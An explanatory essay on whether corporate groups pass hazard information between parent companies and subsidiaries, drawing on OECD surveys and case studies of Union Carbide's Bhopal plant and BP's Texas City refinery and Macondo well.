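# Whether corporate groups keep their subsidiaries informed about the hazards they create

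## What a corporate group is and how safety information moves through it

A corporate group is a parent company and all the companies it controls. Many hazardous activities take place within such groups, which may own chemical plants, oil wells, fleets of self-driving test cars or laboratories that train powerful AI models. The people who could recognise a danger, those running the activity and those able to stop it may work for different companies, sometimes in different countries. Safety in a group therefore depends partly on whether warnings and technical knowledge pass between its companies.

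### Parents, subsidiaries and layers

A parent company controls another company, usually by owning most of its voting shares. The controlled company is a subsidiary, a separate legal person that signs contracts, employs staff and has its own board of directors. A division can look the same to the people who work there, but it is part of a company and has no legal existence of its own. A joint venture has two or more owners, who share control or agree that one of them will run it. The operating company is the company or unit that runs the hazardous activity, whatever its legal form.

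An invented chemicals group might look like this, with each indent one step further from the top:

- Parent company, with a research division inside it
  - Holding company, which manages one region
    - Operating company, which runs a solvent plant
  - Sister company, which runs a similar plant abroad
  - Joint venture, half of which belongs to an outside partner

The ownership chain runs from the parent through the holding company to the operating company, and each company in it is a layer.

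The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked 45 jurisdictions how their laws treat corporate groups. Nearly all the legal definitions in the OECD's *Duties and Responsibilities of Boards in Company Groups* are based on control, which can come from a majority of the shares, the right to appoint most of the board or a contract. An owner can also control a company with less than half of its capital, for instance through shares that carry extra votes. Groups are common, and about a third of almost 8,000 large listed companies in 29 jurisdictions had another corporation as their largest shareholder. A few governments limit the number of layers in a group. For example, an Israeli competition law allows groups with listed companies only a parent and one layer of subsidiaries.

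### Who has to know

After an accident in a corporate group, asking whether "the company" knew of the hazard can mean asking whether anyone in the group knew, whether the operating company knew, or whether someone with the power to act knew.

Suppose a chemist in the parent's research division finds that a solvent decomposes violently above a certain temperature, and files the result. The group now has a record of the hazard, but the operators who store the solvent and set the alarm don't know about it. Now suppose the plant's engineers know that a relief valve is too small, but a new one costs more than the subsidiary's chief executive may spend without the parent's consent. The hazard remains because the people who control the money have never heard of the valve, or have seen it only as a line in a budget request.

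These failures need different remedies. The chemist's finding has to reach the people lower down, in the operating company, who are able to act on it. That would improve hazard awareness, meaning what those people know about the harm their activity could do. For the second failure, either the engineers' finding has to be passed up to the parent or their chief executive needs a bigger budget.

It is not rare for everybody who matters to know about a hazard and do nothing, and in those cases more reporting would not have helped. *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), by researchers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed ten major incidents, including the 2011 explosion at the Pembroke refinery and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. It found that boards and senior leaders were particularly dismissive of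 bad news, and that retaliation against the people who brought it was common in the worst cases.

### Up, down and sideways

Subsidiaries tell the parent how their activities are going. Sites send incident reports and counts of near misses to the operating company's managers, who pass them on to the parent if somebody there thinks them serious enough. Auditors look for problems themselves instead of waiting for reports. The parent sends its subsidiaries what it has learned, such as research results, shared engineering standards and instructions after an accident elsewhere. Sister companies usually have the fewest formal channels for informing each other. A plant manager who has had a near miss may have no reason to call a counterpart abroad, so any lesson that reaches the other plant goes through head office.

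People carry information too. An engineer who transfers from the parent to a subsidiary brings a good deal of knowledge that no manual contains, and takes it away on leaving. A director who sits on two boards can raise at one what came up at the other. Indian regulators rely on this. If an unlisted subsidiary accounts for 20% of a listed group's income or net worth, its board must include an independent director of the parent, which gives that director direct access to the subsidiary's workings. The rule was meant to address financial abuse, but the director could also pass on safety information. The OECD also reports that in Chile a parent's directors may attend any board meeting of a subsidiary and speak there, though not vote. Shared directors hear only what reaches the subsidiary's board, however.

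A group can inform a plant much better than the plant could inform itself. If a stand-alone plant has one serious near miss in ten years, a group with thirty such plants has about three a year to learn from, and it can afford a full-time specialist in whatever nearly went wrong. Whether such specialists do more good at head office or on site has long been disputed. In *Multinational operators, safety management systems and enforcement*, a paper for European inspectors of major-hazard sites, Hailwood (2014) describes some sites that serve the whole company with a particular skill, such as risk assessment, and others that depend on outside consultants. He urges head offices to pool what their subsidiaries learn.

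Hailwood also explains why many do not. A site that joined the group through an acquisition may keep its old habits, and some groups choose to run as separate businesses. The information that does pass between sister companies can be selective. Inspectors who demand an improvement hear that the authorities in another country don't require it. He writes that this claim is sometimes untrue, or is true but about a plant too different to compare.

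A group can also handle safety information worse than a stand-alone company does. Each manager who passes a report on also shortens it, and one whose bonus depends on output has a reason to leave out hazards that could slow production. A regional holding company or a sales company may stand between the plant and the parent's engineers, and its staff may know more about prices than about pressure vessels. It also becomes unclear who is responsible for a hazard, because the parent's specialists assume that the people running the plant have it under control, while those people assume that the specialists would have warned them.

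Lawyers point to limited liability as another reason for silence. An owner can lose only what it invested in a company, which gives a parent some reason not to look closely at its subsidiaries. The OECD suggests that some parent boards may hold back from overseeing safety or environmental matters in their subsidiaries for fear of seeming to accept ultimate liability. It presents this as a possibility for further research and gives no figure for how many boards do it.

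The evidence for filtering is similarly thin. The HSE researchers drew eight themes from their ten incidents, including organisational silos and diffuse responsibility. But they chose the incidents because something had gone badly wrong, had no comparison group of safe companies, and suspect that the same faults exist in organisations that have never had a major accident. They also did not compare companies in groups with standalone companies, so their cases are good evidence that information gets lost inside large organisations but do not show how much an extra layer of ownership adds to the loss.

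### Four handovers and a second line

A small calculation shows why layers could matter even when everyone behaves reasonably. All its numbers are invented. An engineer at the solvent plant reports a hazard to the plant manager, who tells the operating company's chief executive, who tells the head of the holding company, who tells the parent's board. That makes four handovers. If 80% of warnings survive each one, the share that reaches the board is

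0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%.

Each person in the chain has dropped one warning in five, perhaps because it looked minor or because a repair was already on order. Lessons from a sister plant are even less likely to arrive. If they have to pass up through four such handovers and then down through four more, only 17% get through.

Suppose an auditor also visits the plant, reports directly to the parent's board and delivers 60% of the same warnings. Suppose too that the two lines are independent, meaning that a warning lost on one is no more or less likely to be lost on the other. The board then misses a warning only when both lines lose it. The managers lose 59% of warnings and the auditor loses 40%, so the board misses about 24% (0.59 × 0.40) and receives 76%. To match that without the auditor, each of the four people in the chain would have to pass on between 93% and 94% of the warnings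 they hear.

The total depends largely on the auditor's findings being independent of the managers' reports, and that independence is easy to lose. If the auditor starts from the plant manager's own incident log, the auditor will tend to find the hazards that managers are already reporting. In the extreme case, the auditor's 60% includes every warning that gets through the management chain, so the total is 60%.

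Or suppose the auditor reports to the head of the holding company instead of the board, so that both reporting lines pass through the same manager. That manager now hears of 80% of the warnings, up from 51% through the chain alone, but still passes on only four in five, so the board hears of 64%. Even a perfect auditor could not raise the board's figure above 80%. If the manager holds back every warning that would halt production, the auditor does not help those warnings reach the board, and they are probably the ones that matter most.

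The useful facts about a safety specialist are therefore who they answer to, who sets their pay and who receives their reports. An auditor who sends findings to the board but whose bonus depends on the holding company is less independent than they appear on the organisation chart.

### What the law provides and what the OECD recommends

In practice a parent can usually get information from a subsidiary, if only because it can replace the subsidiary's directors. The OECD describes the parent's access as "usually privileged" and notes that written law in most jurisdictions does not directly address it. Norway is an exception, where a subsidiary's board must give the parent's board the information it requests.

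Even less law covers information passing from parent to subsidiary. Of the 45 jurisdictions, only Germany and Norway reported that a subsidiary has any right to information from its parent. The German right covers the parent's solvency, so that the subsidiary can judge whether the parent could compensate it for losses. Norway's rule is broader and requires the parent to inform the subsidiary's board before making a final decision that may be important to the subsidiary. In almost all the jurisdictions, then, a subsidiary using a process its parent designed has no right under company law to be told if the parent discovers that the process is dangerous. Safety statutes may give it that right, but the survey did not set out to cover them.

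Directors' duties follow the same company boundaries. In 35 of the 45 jurisdictions, directors owe loyalty and care only to the company on whose board they sit, even when another company controls it. Other systems are less strict. In Portugal, for example, a parent with a formal subordination agreement may give a subsidiary's board binding instructions, including harmful ones, and directors who carry them out are not liable. Of the 45 jurisdictions, 19 reported no explicit requirement that a parent's board oversee risk management across the group.

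Two non-binding OECD documents recommend how information should move through a corporate group. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) covers information going up to the parent. Regulators should ensure that the directors of a listed parent have access to key information about its subsidiaries' activities, and groups with large or complex risks should consider having the people who manage group-wide risk report directly to the board. The guidance on passing information down to subsidiaries is specific to the chemical industry. The *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* recommend that an enterprise give each subsidiary "full access to all safety-related information", including new research results and techniques that could make an accident less likely. They also recommend that an investor with a stake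 in a hazardous business it does not run, as often happens in a joint venture, consider writing safety standards into a contract.

The most practical of these texts is the OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), which addresses directors and chief executives in industries where a fire, explosion or toxic release could harm many people. It contains a list of questions that leaders score red, amber or green. They are to answer the questions themselves before discussing them with staff, rather than pass the form to the safety manager. The questions include whether one board member is responsible for process safety, whether the subject is on the agenda of every board meeting, whether the same standards apply at every site in the world, and whether leaders have learned from incidents at the group's other sites. Another question is whether they work to make it easier for bad news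 to reach the top, for instance with a direct route from the shop floor to senior leaders or from a national board to an overseas headquarters. Such a route is a second line of the kind in the calculation above. The list draws on practical experience, since the drafting group included people from DuPont, Dow Corning and Shell as well as regulators. But when the HSE team searched for research on whether good corporate governance improves safety, it found very little and concluded that the link is not yet clear.

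### Kinds of safety board

An independent safety board is a body outside the operating company's management that reviews the company's safety. Companies use this name, and similar ones, for several quite different bodies.

| Body | Who usually sits on it | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Outside experts whom the company invites | Recommend, and sometimes publish |
| Monitor | An outsider who takes up the post under a settlement or an order from a court or regulator | Check the company against a list of promises and report to whoever required the checks |
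| Board committee | Directors, ideally independent of management | Question executives, hire outside experts, advise the full board |
| Internal council | Senior managers and specialists | Approve, delay or refuse a particular activity, unless the chief executive overrules it |

A body's powers matter more than its name. One important difference is whether it can demand documents and talk to staff without asking management first, or only read what management sends. Another is whether it can stop an activity or only advise against it. It also matters who appoints the members, who can dismiss them and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings.

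The power to stop an activity often does not come with independence. An internal council can delay a product launch the same day, but its members may owe their careers to the executive who wants the launch, and a council made up of the operating company's own managers is not independent at all. A monitor is much harder to pressure but usually has no authority over daily operations. Under the OECD principles, a board committee monitors and advises, while the whole board remains responsible for the decision unless the law provides otherwise. A safety committee can therefore halt an activity only if the board has given it that power.

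A board's sources of information matter as much as its powers. A panel of distinguished outsiders that depends on management for its papers receives only the warnings that get through the existing reporting chain, which is 41% of them in the invented example. The panel may judge those warnings more wisely than the directors would, but it cannot ask about the 59% it never received.

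## Union Carbide and the Bhopal plant

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city of some 900,000 people in central India. A subsidiary of the American chemicals group Union Carbide Corporation ran the plant. The group's longest experience with the chemical was at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, which had handled it for 18 years. Staff there could pass on what they knew to Bhopal directly or through the parent's head office in Danbury, Connecticut. Two safety surveys, one of Bhopal in 1982 and one of Institute in 1984, are the best evidence of how well either route worked.

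Nobody has established how many people died. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008), a teaching case on engineering ethics, gives estimates of the immediate deaths ranging from the Indian government's figure of about 2,000 to the 10,000 that local activists favour. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities*, a paper on the ethics of the disaster, puts deaths within the first weeks at between 3,000 and 10,000. By 1990 the state government had listed 3,818 deaths for compensation. Another 200,000 to 300,000 people suffered respiratory and other injuries.

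### The plant and its owners

Union Carbide Corporation held 50.9% of Union Carbide India Limited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, which covered the parent's press conference of March 1985. Peterson gives 50.1% for the stake the parent sold in 1994. Indian financial institutions and thousands of private investors held the rest. Either stake gave the parent control, but Indian law limited how it could use that control. Foreign companies could not own all of an Indian subsidiary, and the government had to approve the type and length of each foreign specialist's employment, so Union Carbide could not freely station American engineers at Bhopal. Instead, the first Indian managers and supervisors of the methyl isocyanate unit trained in West Virginia in 1981 and 1982 and took what they had learned home.

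The plant made a modest profit in 1981 and lost money afterwards, because farmers were switching to cheaper pesticides. As its prospects worsened, many of the trained staff left for better jobs, and less skilled people replaced them. Union Carbide had recommended 3 supervisors and 12 workers for each shift in the unit, but the plant cut this to 1 supervisor and 6 workers. In the same years, as Peterson describes, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary reviewed the plant's production costs and discussed selling it, so financial information was evidently getting from India to Connecticut.

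The parent also knew the plant's technology. Praful Bidwai, an Indian engineer and journalist cited in the magazine Multinational Monitor (1987), reported that Union Carbide had designed the plant and had to approve and inspect all its major equipment. Edward Munoz, a former managing director of the Indian company, said in an affidavit that the parent had insisted on bulk storage in the early 1970s. Some courts have since treated this kind of superior knowledge as a reason to hold a parent responsible.

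### What water does in a storage tank

Methyl isocyanate is a liquid that boils at 39 °C. It reacts with water and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction. If the tank cannot lose heat as quickly as the reaction produces it, the temperature climbs until the liquid boils and the pressure forces the safety valve open. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. Cold storage slows the early stage of the reaction and gives the operators time to notice it.

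A small amount of water is enough to start a reaction in methyl isocyanate. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the parent's own investigation, puts the water at 450 to 900 kg in a tank holding 41 tonnes of the chemical, or about one to two per cent by weight. In October the operators had run a still too hot, and the liquid they sent to the tank contained 12% to 16% chloroform when the limit was 0.5%. As the chloroform broke down it corroded the steel, and iron from the steel sped up further reactions. The temperature passed 200 °C. The pressure must have averaged 13.4 bar while the tank emptied, about three and a half times the tank's design pressure.

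Jackson Browning, Union Carbide's vice-president for health, safety and environment, told reporters in March 1985 why the same quantity of water would not cause a disaster at Institute. N. D. Jayaprakash quotes him at length in *The Crime of Union Carbide 04*, an article on the website of the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that funds medical care for survivors. The table compares Institute, as Browning and Jayaprakash describe it, with Bhopal on the night of the leak.

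| Safeguard | Institute | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Storage temperature | Never above 5 °C | About 15 to 20 °C, with the refrigeration off since June |
| Temperature alarm | Would sound within an hour of water entering | Disconnected |
| Scrubber, which destroys the chemical with caustic soda | Working, 60,000 pounds an hour | On standby, 21,000 pounds an hour at most |
| Flare, which burns escaping gas | Working | Out of service for pipe repairs |

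Browning thought the operators at Institute would have four or five hours before the safety valve opened. At Bhopal the tank's pressure was normal at 10.20 in the evening, and by 12.45 there was a high level of gas in the air.

### The 1982 survey of Bhopal

A Union Carbide team from Danbury inspected the plant in May 1982, five months after a fatal gas leak there. *Bhopal Lives*, an article about the survivors, reports that the team found 61 safety and maintenance problems, 30 of them major. That count is second-hand, and Union Carbide mentions only "some safety issues".

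Union Carbide replied on its website, in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding the Bhopal Tragedy of 1984* (2012), that there had been no safety concerns before the disaster. The company says the visit was a routine review and that the plant was responsible for addressing the issues the team identified. It also says the plant dealt with all of them well before December 1984 and that none had anything to do with the leak. Union Carbide does not list the repairs there or name anyone who checked them.

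The dates give some support to the last part of this reply. The plant switched off the refrigeration in June 1984, and the alarm, the scrubber and the flare also went out of use that year, so the inspectors could not have reported these faults in 1982.

Other evidence counts against the claim that all was well. *Bhopal disaster*, an archived history, describes a methyl isocyanate leak in October 1982, five months after the inspection, in which a supervisor suffered severe chemical burns, and further leaks of several chemicals during 1983 and 1984. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, lists a poor response to safety concerns from inspections among the disaster's root causes, along with staff cuts and weak maintenance. The leaks could have happened even if the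 plant had made every repair on the inspectors' list, but the committee's finding is harder to reconcile with a completed list. Without the list itself and a record of each repair, it is impossible to say which of the 61 items, if any, would have mattered on the night of the disaster.

### The 1984 survey of Institute

The second document is an internal safety survey of the methyl isocyanate unit at Institute, dated 11 September 1984, less than three months before the disaster. Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, released it in early 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*, the surveyors warned that a runaway reaction could cause a storage tank to fail catastrophically, and feared that the response "would not be timely or effective enough" to save the tank.

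Managers at Institute received the survey, because Browning said they acted on it at once. An engineer writing in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* says that "Union Carbide management" received the results on 11 September, but doesn't name anyone. It is less clear whether the survey reached the top of the company. Warren Anderson, the chairman and chief executive, told Waxman's subcommittee after the disaster that he could not imagine such a thing ever happening, so he had either not heard of the survey or not taken it seriously.

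Union Carbide did not claim to have sent the Institute survey to India. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat* reports the company's defence. Browning said that the danger at Institute had been "in no way imminent" and that a "simple change in procedures" had removed it. He said the company had "no reason to share" the survey with the managers at Bhopal because their plant did not have the main flaw it described, a cooling system that could leak water into the tanks. Officials called such surveys a "devil's advocate" exercise, and Anderson told another congressman that this one presented a worst case.

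Browning's technical reason is partly right. The Loss Prevention Bulletin confirms that the refrigeration for Bhopal's storage tanks used a coolant without water so that a leak could not contaminate the contents. But such plants have more than one cooling system. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, the surveyors were worried about the condenser on the refining still, which turns methyl isocyanate vapour back into liquid on its way to the tanks. If its cooling water leaked, the water could run into storage with the product, and milder contamination by this route had already happened. The Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019) reproduces a design drawing in which Bhopal's condenser also uses cooling water. If Browning meant this flaw, his reason was wrong.

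The water probably did not come from Bhopal's condenser on 2 December, because the plant had stopped making methyl isocyanate on 23 October. A better argument for sending the survey is that, besides describing how water might get in, it contained a warning that staff might not react in time once it had. That warning applied to any plant storing the chemical in bulk. It applied especially to Bhopal, because Union Carbide had built the plant from Institute's blueprints and its tanks were by then warm and had no working temperature alarm.

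Sending the survey to India might have made a difference, although the managers there could have ignored it. They were already breaking Union Carbide's rule on cold storage, and according to Peterson they had drained the refrigerant for use elsewhere in the plant. But from the survey they would have learned something that wasn't in the rule, that engineers at the better-equipped plant doubted whether they could stop a runaway reaction. If Danbury had also asked the managers to confirm that Bhopal's own safeguards were working, and they had answered honestly, the parent would have learned that the refrigeration was off.

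### How the water got in

Union Carbide's wider defence is that an employee put the water into the tank on purpose. In March 1985 Anderson said only that the act "could have been" deliberate and that the company had not used the word sabotage. By November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, Browning was saying that the company had "all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act".

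Union Carbide sets out its full sabotage theory in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It writes that the engineering consultants Arthur D. Little concluded that someone must have put water into the tank deliberately, because the plant's systems would have prevented it from entering by accident. By its account, the valve nearest to a pipe-washing job that evening was closed and did not leak. An employee found a pressure gauge missing from the tank the next morning, which the company calls a key factor in its theory. It says that India's Central Bureau of Investigation questioned this man for six days to make him change his story. The company has never published the saboteur's name, but it says that the Indian authorities know who he was and would not pursue him because, as litigants, they wanted to blame Union Carbide.

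In what Peterson calls the generally accepted account, workers were washing pipes near the tanks without first inserting a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the pipe beyond it. Drain valves had clogged, so the water backed up and ran through one valve that was normally open and another that somebody had left partly open. This fits the operators' failure to get the tank to hold pressure on 30 November and 1 December. The Loss Prevention Bulletin infers that nitrogen was probably escaping by the same path that the water later took. According to a news story that Sikh Heritage Education reposted, a report to the Indian Parliament blamed the plant's design and poor precautions and called sabotage "obviously an afterthought".

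Both sides in the dispute over the cause had money at stake, and the evidence was poor from the start. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work, notes that Union Carbide's first investigators had limited access to documents and staff. Thirty years later, a 2014 review in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* still listed three theories: pipe washing, sabotage, and water and other contaminants seeping in over many weeks. It concluded that nobody can now know exactly what was in the tank. Sabotage remains possible, but Union Carbide has not proved it.

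Whether sabotage caused the leak matters less for the two surveys than the company suggests. A saboteur could explain the water but not the warm tank or the missing alarm. In defending the Institute plant, Browning himself argued that even this much water would do no great harm where the safeguards worked. Union Carbide now says that Bhopal's safety systems could not have contained a reaction of that size because the plant's designers had not allowed for one. If so, the people at Bhopal needed even more to be warned that such a reaction was possible.

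### Findings that no company owned

Union Carbide and its critics disagree about who was responsible for carrying out the 1982 recommendations. At the press conference in March 1985, Anderson said that the parent delegated most safety matters to its subsidiaries and had not known of the problems at Bhopal. He blamed the plant's American-trained Indian workers for lax supervision. Dow, which acquired Union Carbide in 2001, still stresses in its statement *Bhopal* that the Indian company owned and operated the plant. Jayaprakash counters that the parent's management had overall control and applied a lower safety standard in India. Peterson is more cautious and attributes the rush to blame the parent partly to a common belief that multinationals control their subsidiaries very closely.

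On Anderson's account, the team from Danbury had given the plant advice, and the plant could decide for itself when it had done enough. Jayaprakash's account implies that Danbury should have gone back to check. Union Carbide has drawn on both positions. It says that every item from 1982 was completed, but also that it knew nothing of the plant's condition in 1984. These claims can both be true if head office stopped checking once the plant had reported the work as done. Ron Van Mynen, who led the parent's investigators, said that his colleagues "were shocked by what they saw" at Bhopal after the leak, by which time the refrigeration had been off for five months.

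The subsidiary and its parent each need someone responsible for every audit finding. The person at the plant needs money and a deadline for the repair. The parent's representative must be independent of the plant's managers and inspect the repair in person, more than once, because a plant that is losing money and trained staff can undo its repairs within a year. Union Carbide had the expertise to check the Bhopal plant, which its subsidiary ran, but by its own account nothing obliged it to keep checking.

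Someone at the Institute plant was responsible for acting on the 1984 survey, and officials there changed their procedures. No one was responsible for asking which other plants stored the same chemical. After the disaster, when the company had to defend itself, Browning gave his reason for not sharing the survey. His explanation is not evidence that anyone had compared the Institute and Bhopal plants in September 1984.

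After the disaster, lessons from Bhopal did reach Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Anderson and Browning promised to apply the findings from Bhopal at the company's factories worldwide. According to the National Academies, the company kept the methyl isocyanate unit at Institute shut for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment. On 11 August 1985, the Institute site had its own toxic leak. *Corporate Killing* (Jones, 1988), a book hostile to the industry, compares this leak closely with Bhopal.

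## BP's Texas City refinery and the Macondo well

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. For three years, auditors, consultants and the refinery's own managers had been warning of a serious accident. Some of these warnings stayed within the refinery, but others reached BP's headquarters in London, so BP's executives could hardly say, as Union Carbide's had after Bhopal, that they had not known what condition their plant was in.

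BP then commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. On the day the panel published its recommendations, BP promised to implement them, according to Reliable Plant. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. This second accident is a rough check on how much of the company the reforms had covered.

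### What exploded, and who ran it

The fullest account of the Texas City explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which drew on over 30,000 documents and 370 interviews. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet, and at 1.04 p.m. it read 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. The liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, forced open the safety valves and shot out of a vent stack of 1950s design, which had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent equipment.

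BP took over the refinery after merging with its owner, Amoco, in 1999. A subsidiary, BP Products North America Inc., settled with the workplace regulator after the explosion, but reports and orders did not follow the legal ownership chain. BP treated the refinery as a "business unit" whose leader answered to refining executives, then to the chief executive of the refining and marketing segment, and finally to the group chief executive in London. Texas City is therefore better evidence about layers of management than about legal boundaries between companies. Most groups have both, and a regional manager can shorten a report whichever company employs them.

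### How far each warning travelled

The most specific warnings were in the tower's operating history. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the vent system. Staff reported five as environmental releases and did not record the other three in any database. The company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

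Warnings about the refinery as a whole travelled much further.

| Date | Warning | Who is known to have received it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study raised "serious concerns" about a major accident, after more than 80 releases of oil or gas in two years | Executives in London |
| September 2003 | Auditors found the equipment in poor condition and safety repairs overdue | The site's leader, and BP's internal auditors in London |
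| September 2004 | Process safety figures put the refinery in the high-risk category | The group's refining leaders |
| October 2004 | The refinery's leader presented the year's fatal accidents, with photographs of the dead | The segment's chief executive and the senior executive team |
| January 2005 | Consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | The refinery's managers, then two visiting vice-presidents in February |
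| 15 March 2005 | A safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | The refinery's managers |

One of the worst losses of information happened near the top of the group. BP's policy required each business unit leader to send an annual safety report to the group chief executive, but in practice the leaders came to send it only to the staff of the vice-president for refining. The staff merged it with reports from the other refineries and sent the result to the segment's managers, who compiled their own report. The report for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety to the chief executive but omitted Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths that year. The safety reports to the board of directors omitted them too.

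Yet much information about the refinery did reach London. The vice-president for refining responded to the 2002 study by asking how the site had "gotten into such a poor state". A second study, in October 2002, traced the problem to a decade of falling maintenance budgets, during which total maintenance spending fell 41%. That same month the vice-president warned business unit leaders that refining was in a financial "crisis mode". Two years later, after the three deaths, the group's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored.

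Texas City was therefore only partly a failure to pass information up the company. Executives cannot act on a tower's startup records if they never see them, and a chief executive who reads a report that omits the deaths may well think things are improving. But the people who received the 2002 studies and the presentations of 2004 and early 2005 could have provided more money, and better reporting alone would not have changed what they did with the information.

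BP also had a chance to learn from Texas City's sister refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland, which had three serious incidents in 2000. The HSE investigated them and concluded that BP's decentralised management had impaired the development of a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. In 2004 three senior BP engineers published the lessons, including that companies need separate measures of major hazards because counts of lost working days are a poor measure of them. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a number of managers, including executives, had little awareness of the lessons.

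### Why a good injury rate was misleading

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP mostly measured personal safety. It used a standard American formula:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are what 100 people work in a year. BP's version included deaths, which the regulator's did not, but gave a death the same weight as an injury. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, three deaths raise the rate by 0.17, the same as three cuts that need stitches.

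Even a formula that gave deaths more weight would react too late, because explosions are rare. If neglect raises a refinery's annual chance of a fatal explosion from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10, there is still no explosion in nine years out of ten, and in those years the injury rate doesn't reflect the added danger. The rate may even improve, since a campaign about gloves and driving prevents many ordinary injuries but doesn't fix corroded pipes.

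In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the segment's chief executive, but other safety figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004 the number of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year, while the completion rate for process safety repairs and other actions fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager observed that the completion rate had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. Cost counted for half of the bonus and safety for a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the formula was the injury rate.

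Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever" and thanked them for efforts that had raised everyone's bonus. The vice-president responsible for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The executives had the warnings as well as the injury rate and acted on the injury rate, which is unusually direct evidence that a bad measure did harm. Izundu, in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes the Baker Panel's finding that BP had made this mistake across its American refineries.

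### Hopkins's argument about reporting lines

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thinks the explanation lies in who worked for whom. He argued this about Texas City in 2008 and about Macondo in 2012, and again with two engineers, Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*

1. BP ran its sites as largely autonomous businesses, and each site's leader had targets for cost and output.
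2. The site's engineers and safety specialists worked for that leader or for managers under them.
3. When a specialist proposed something expensive, the first person to judge it was therefore a manager whose targets it would hurt. That manager could reject it before any senior engineer had considered the technical case.
4. Specialists at head office wrote guidance but did not check whether sites followed it, so standards drifted apart.
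5. Safety specialists should instead answer to a central function, with its own line to the top of the company and the authority to intervene.

The history of Texas City supports much of this. Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice-president and wrote detailed standards for its refineries. After the merger, BP dismantled this structure, which saved money, and replaced it with voluntary committees. Health, safety and environment together typically made up less than a fifth of the weighting in the contracts that helped determine managers' pay. The Baker Panel described the result as "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategy.

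BP's head office controlled its sites' financial performance but left process safety to the sites, as Engineers Ireland points out. In 1999 head office told all the refineries to cut costs by 25%, and Texas City came close. The leader of another business unit thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, which might have been harder in a more centralised company. Hopkins's remedy is therefore better understood as central control of technical safety alone, by people with no responsibility for costs. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended a similar arrangement to NASA, in which an independent engineering authority would own the technical requirements and only that authority could waive them.

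Many companies compromise by giving a site's safety manager two bosses, one at the site and one at head office. Monteiro and colleagues doubt that this lasts, because usually only one boss chooses the safety manager, sets their goals and judges their work, and the other becomes an adviser whom the site consults when it wants to. They prefer to make the head-office specialist the real boss, with the site's leader receiving technical services.

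Centralising control has drawbacks. Senior people at the centre can become overloaded and slow to decide, and Toyota later had trouble in North America because its head office in Japan kept too much control. An engineer who answers to a distant office may also hear less from the site. The second part of *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* proposes keeping safety experts at the sites but having them answer to senior specialists, through an independent reporting line to the top. It observes that companies resist this idea and usually reorganise only after a major accident.

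The evidence that the remedy works is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Hopkins developed his argument by studying accidents, where one can nearly always find a manager who discounted a warning. Savitha Balu's 2019 thesis on the argument examines how far hierarchies limit what technical experts can do for safety in corporate decisions. In 2016 and 2017, Monteiro and colleagues observed meetings, interviewed staff and read internal documents at an oil company. They describe three situations in which they think decentralisation contributed to a bad outcome. But they chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and they had no centralised company to compare it with. Their study can show how a local manager comes to overrule an engineer, but not how often this happens in centralised companies or how many accidents centralisation would prevent.

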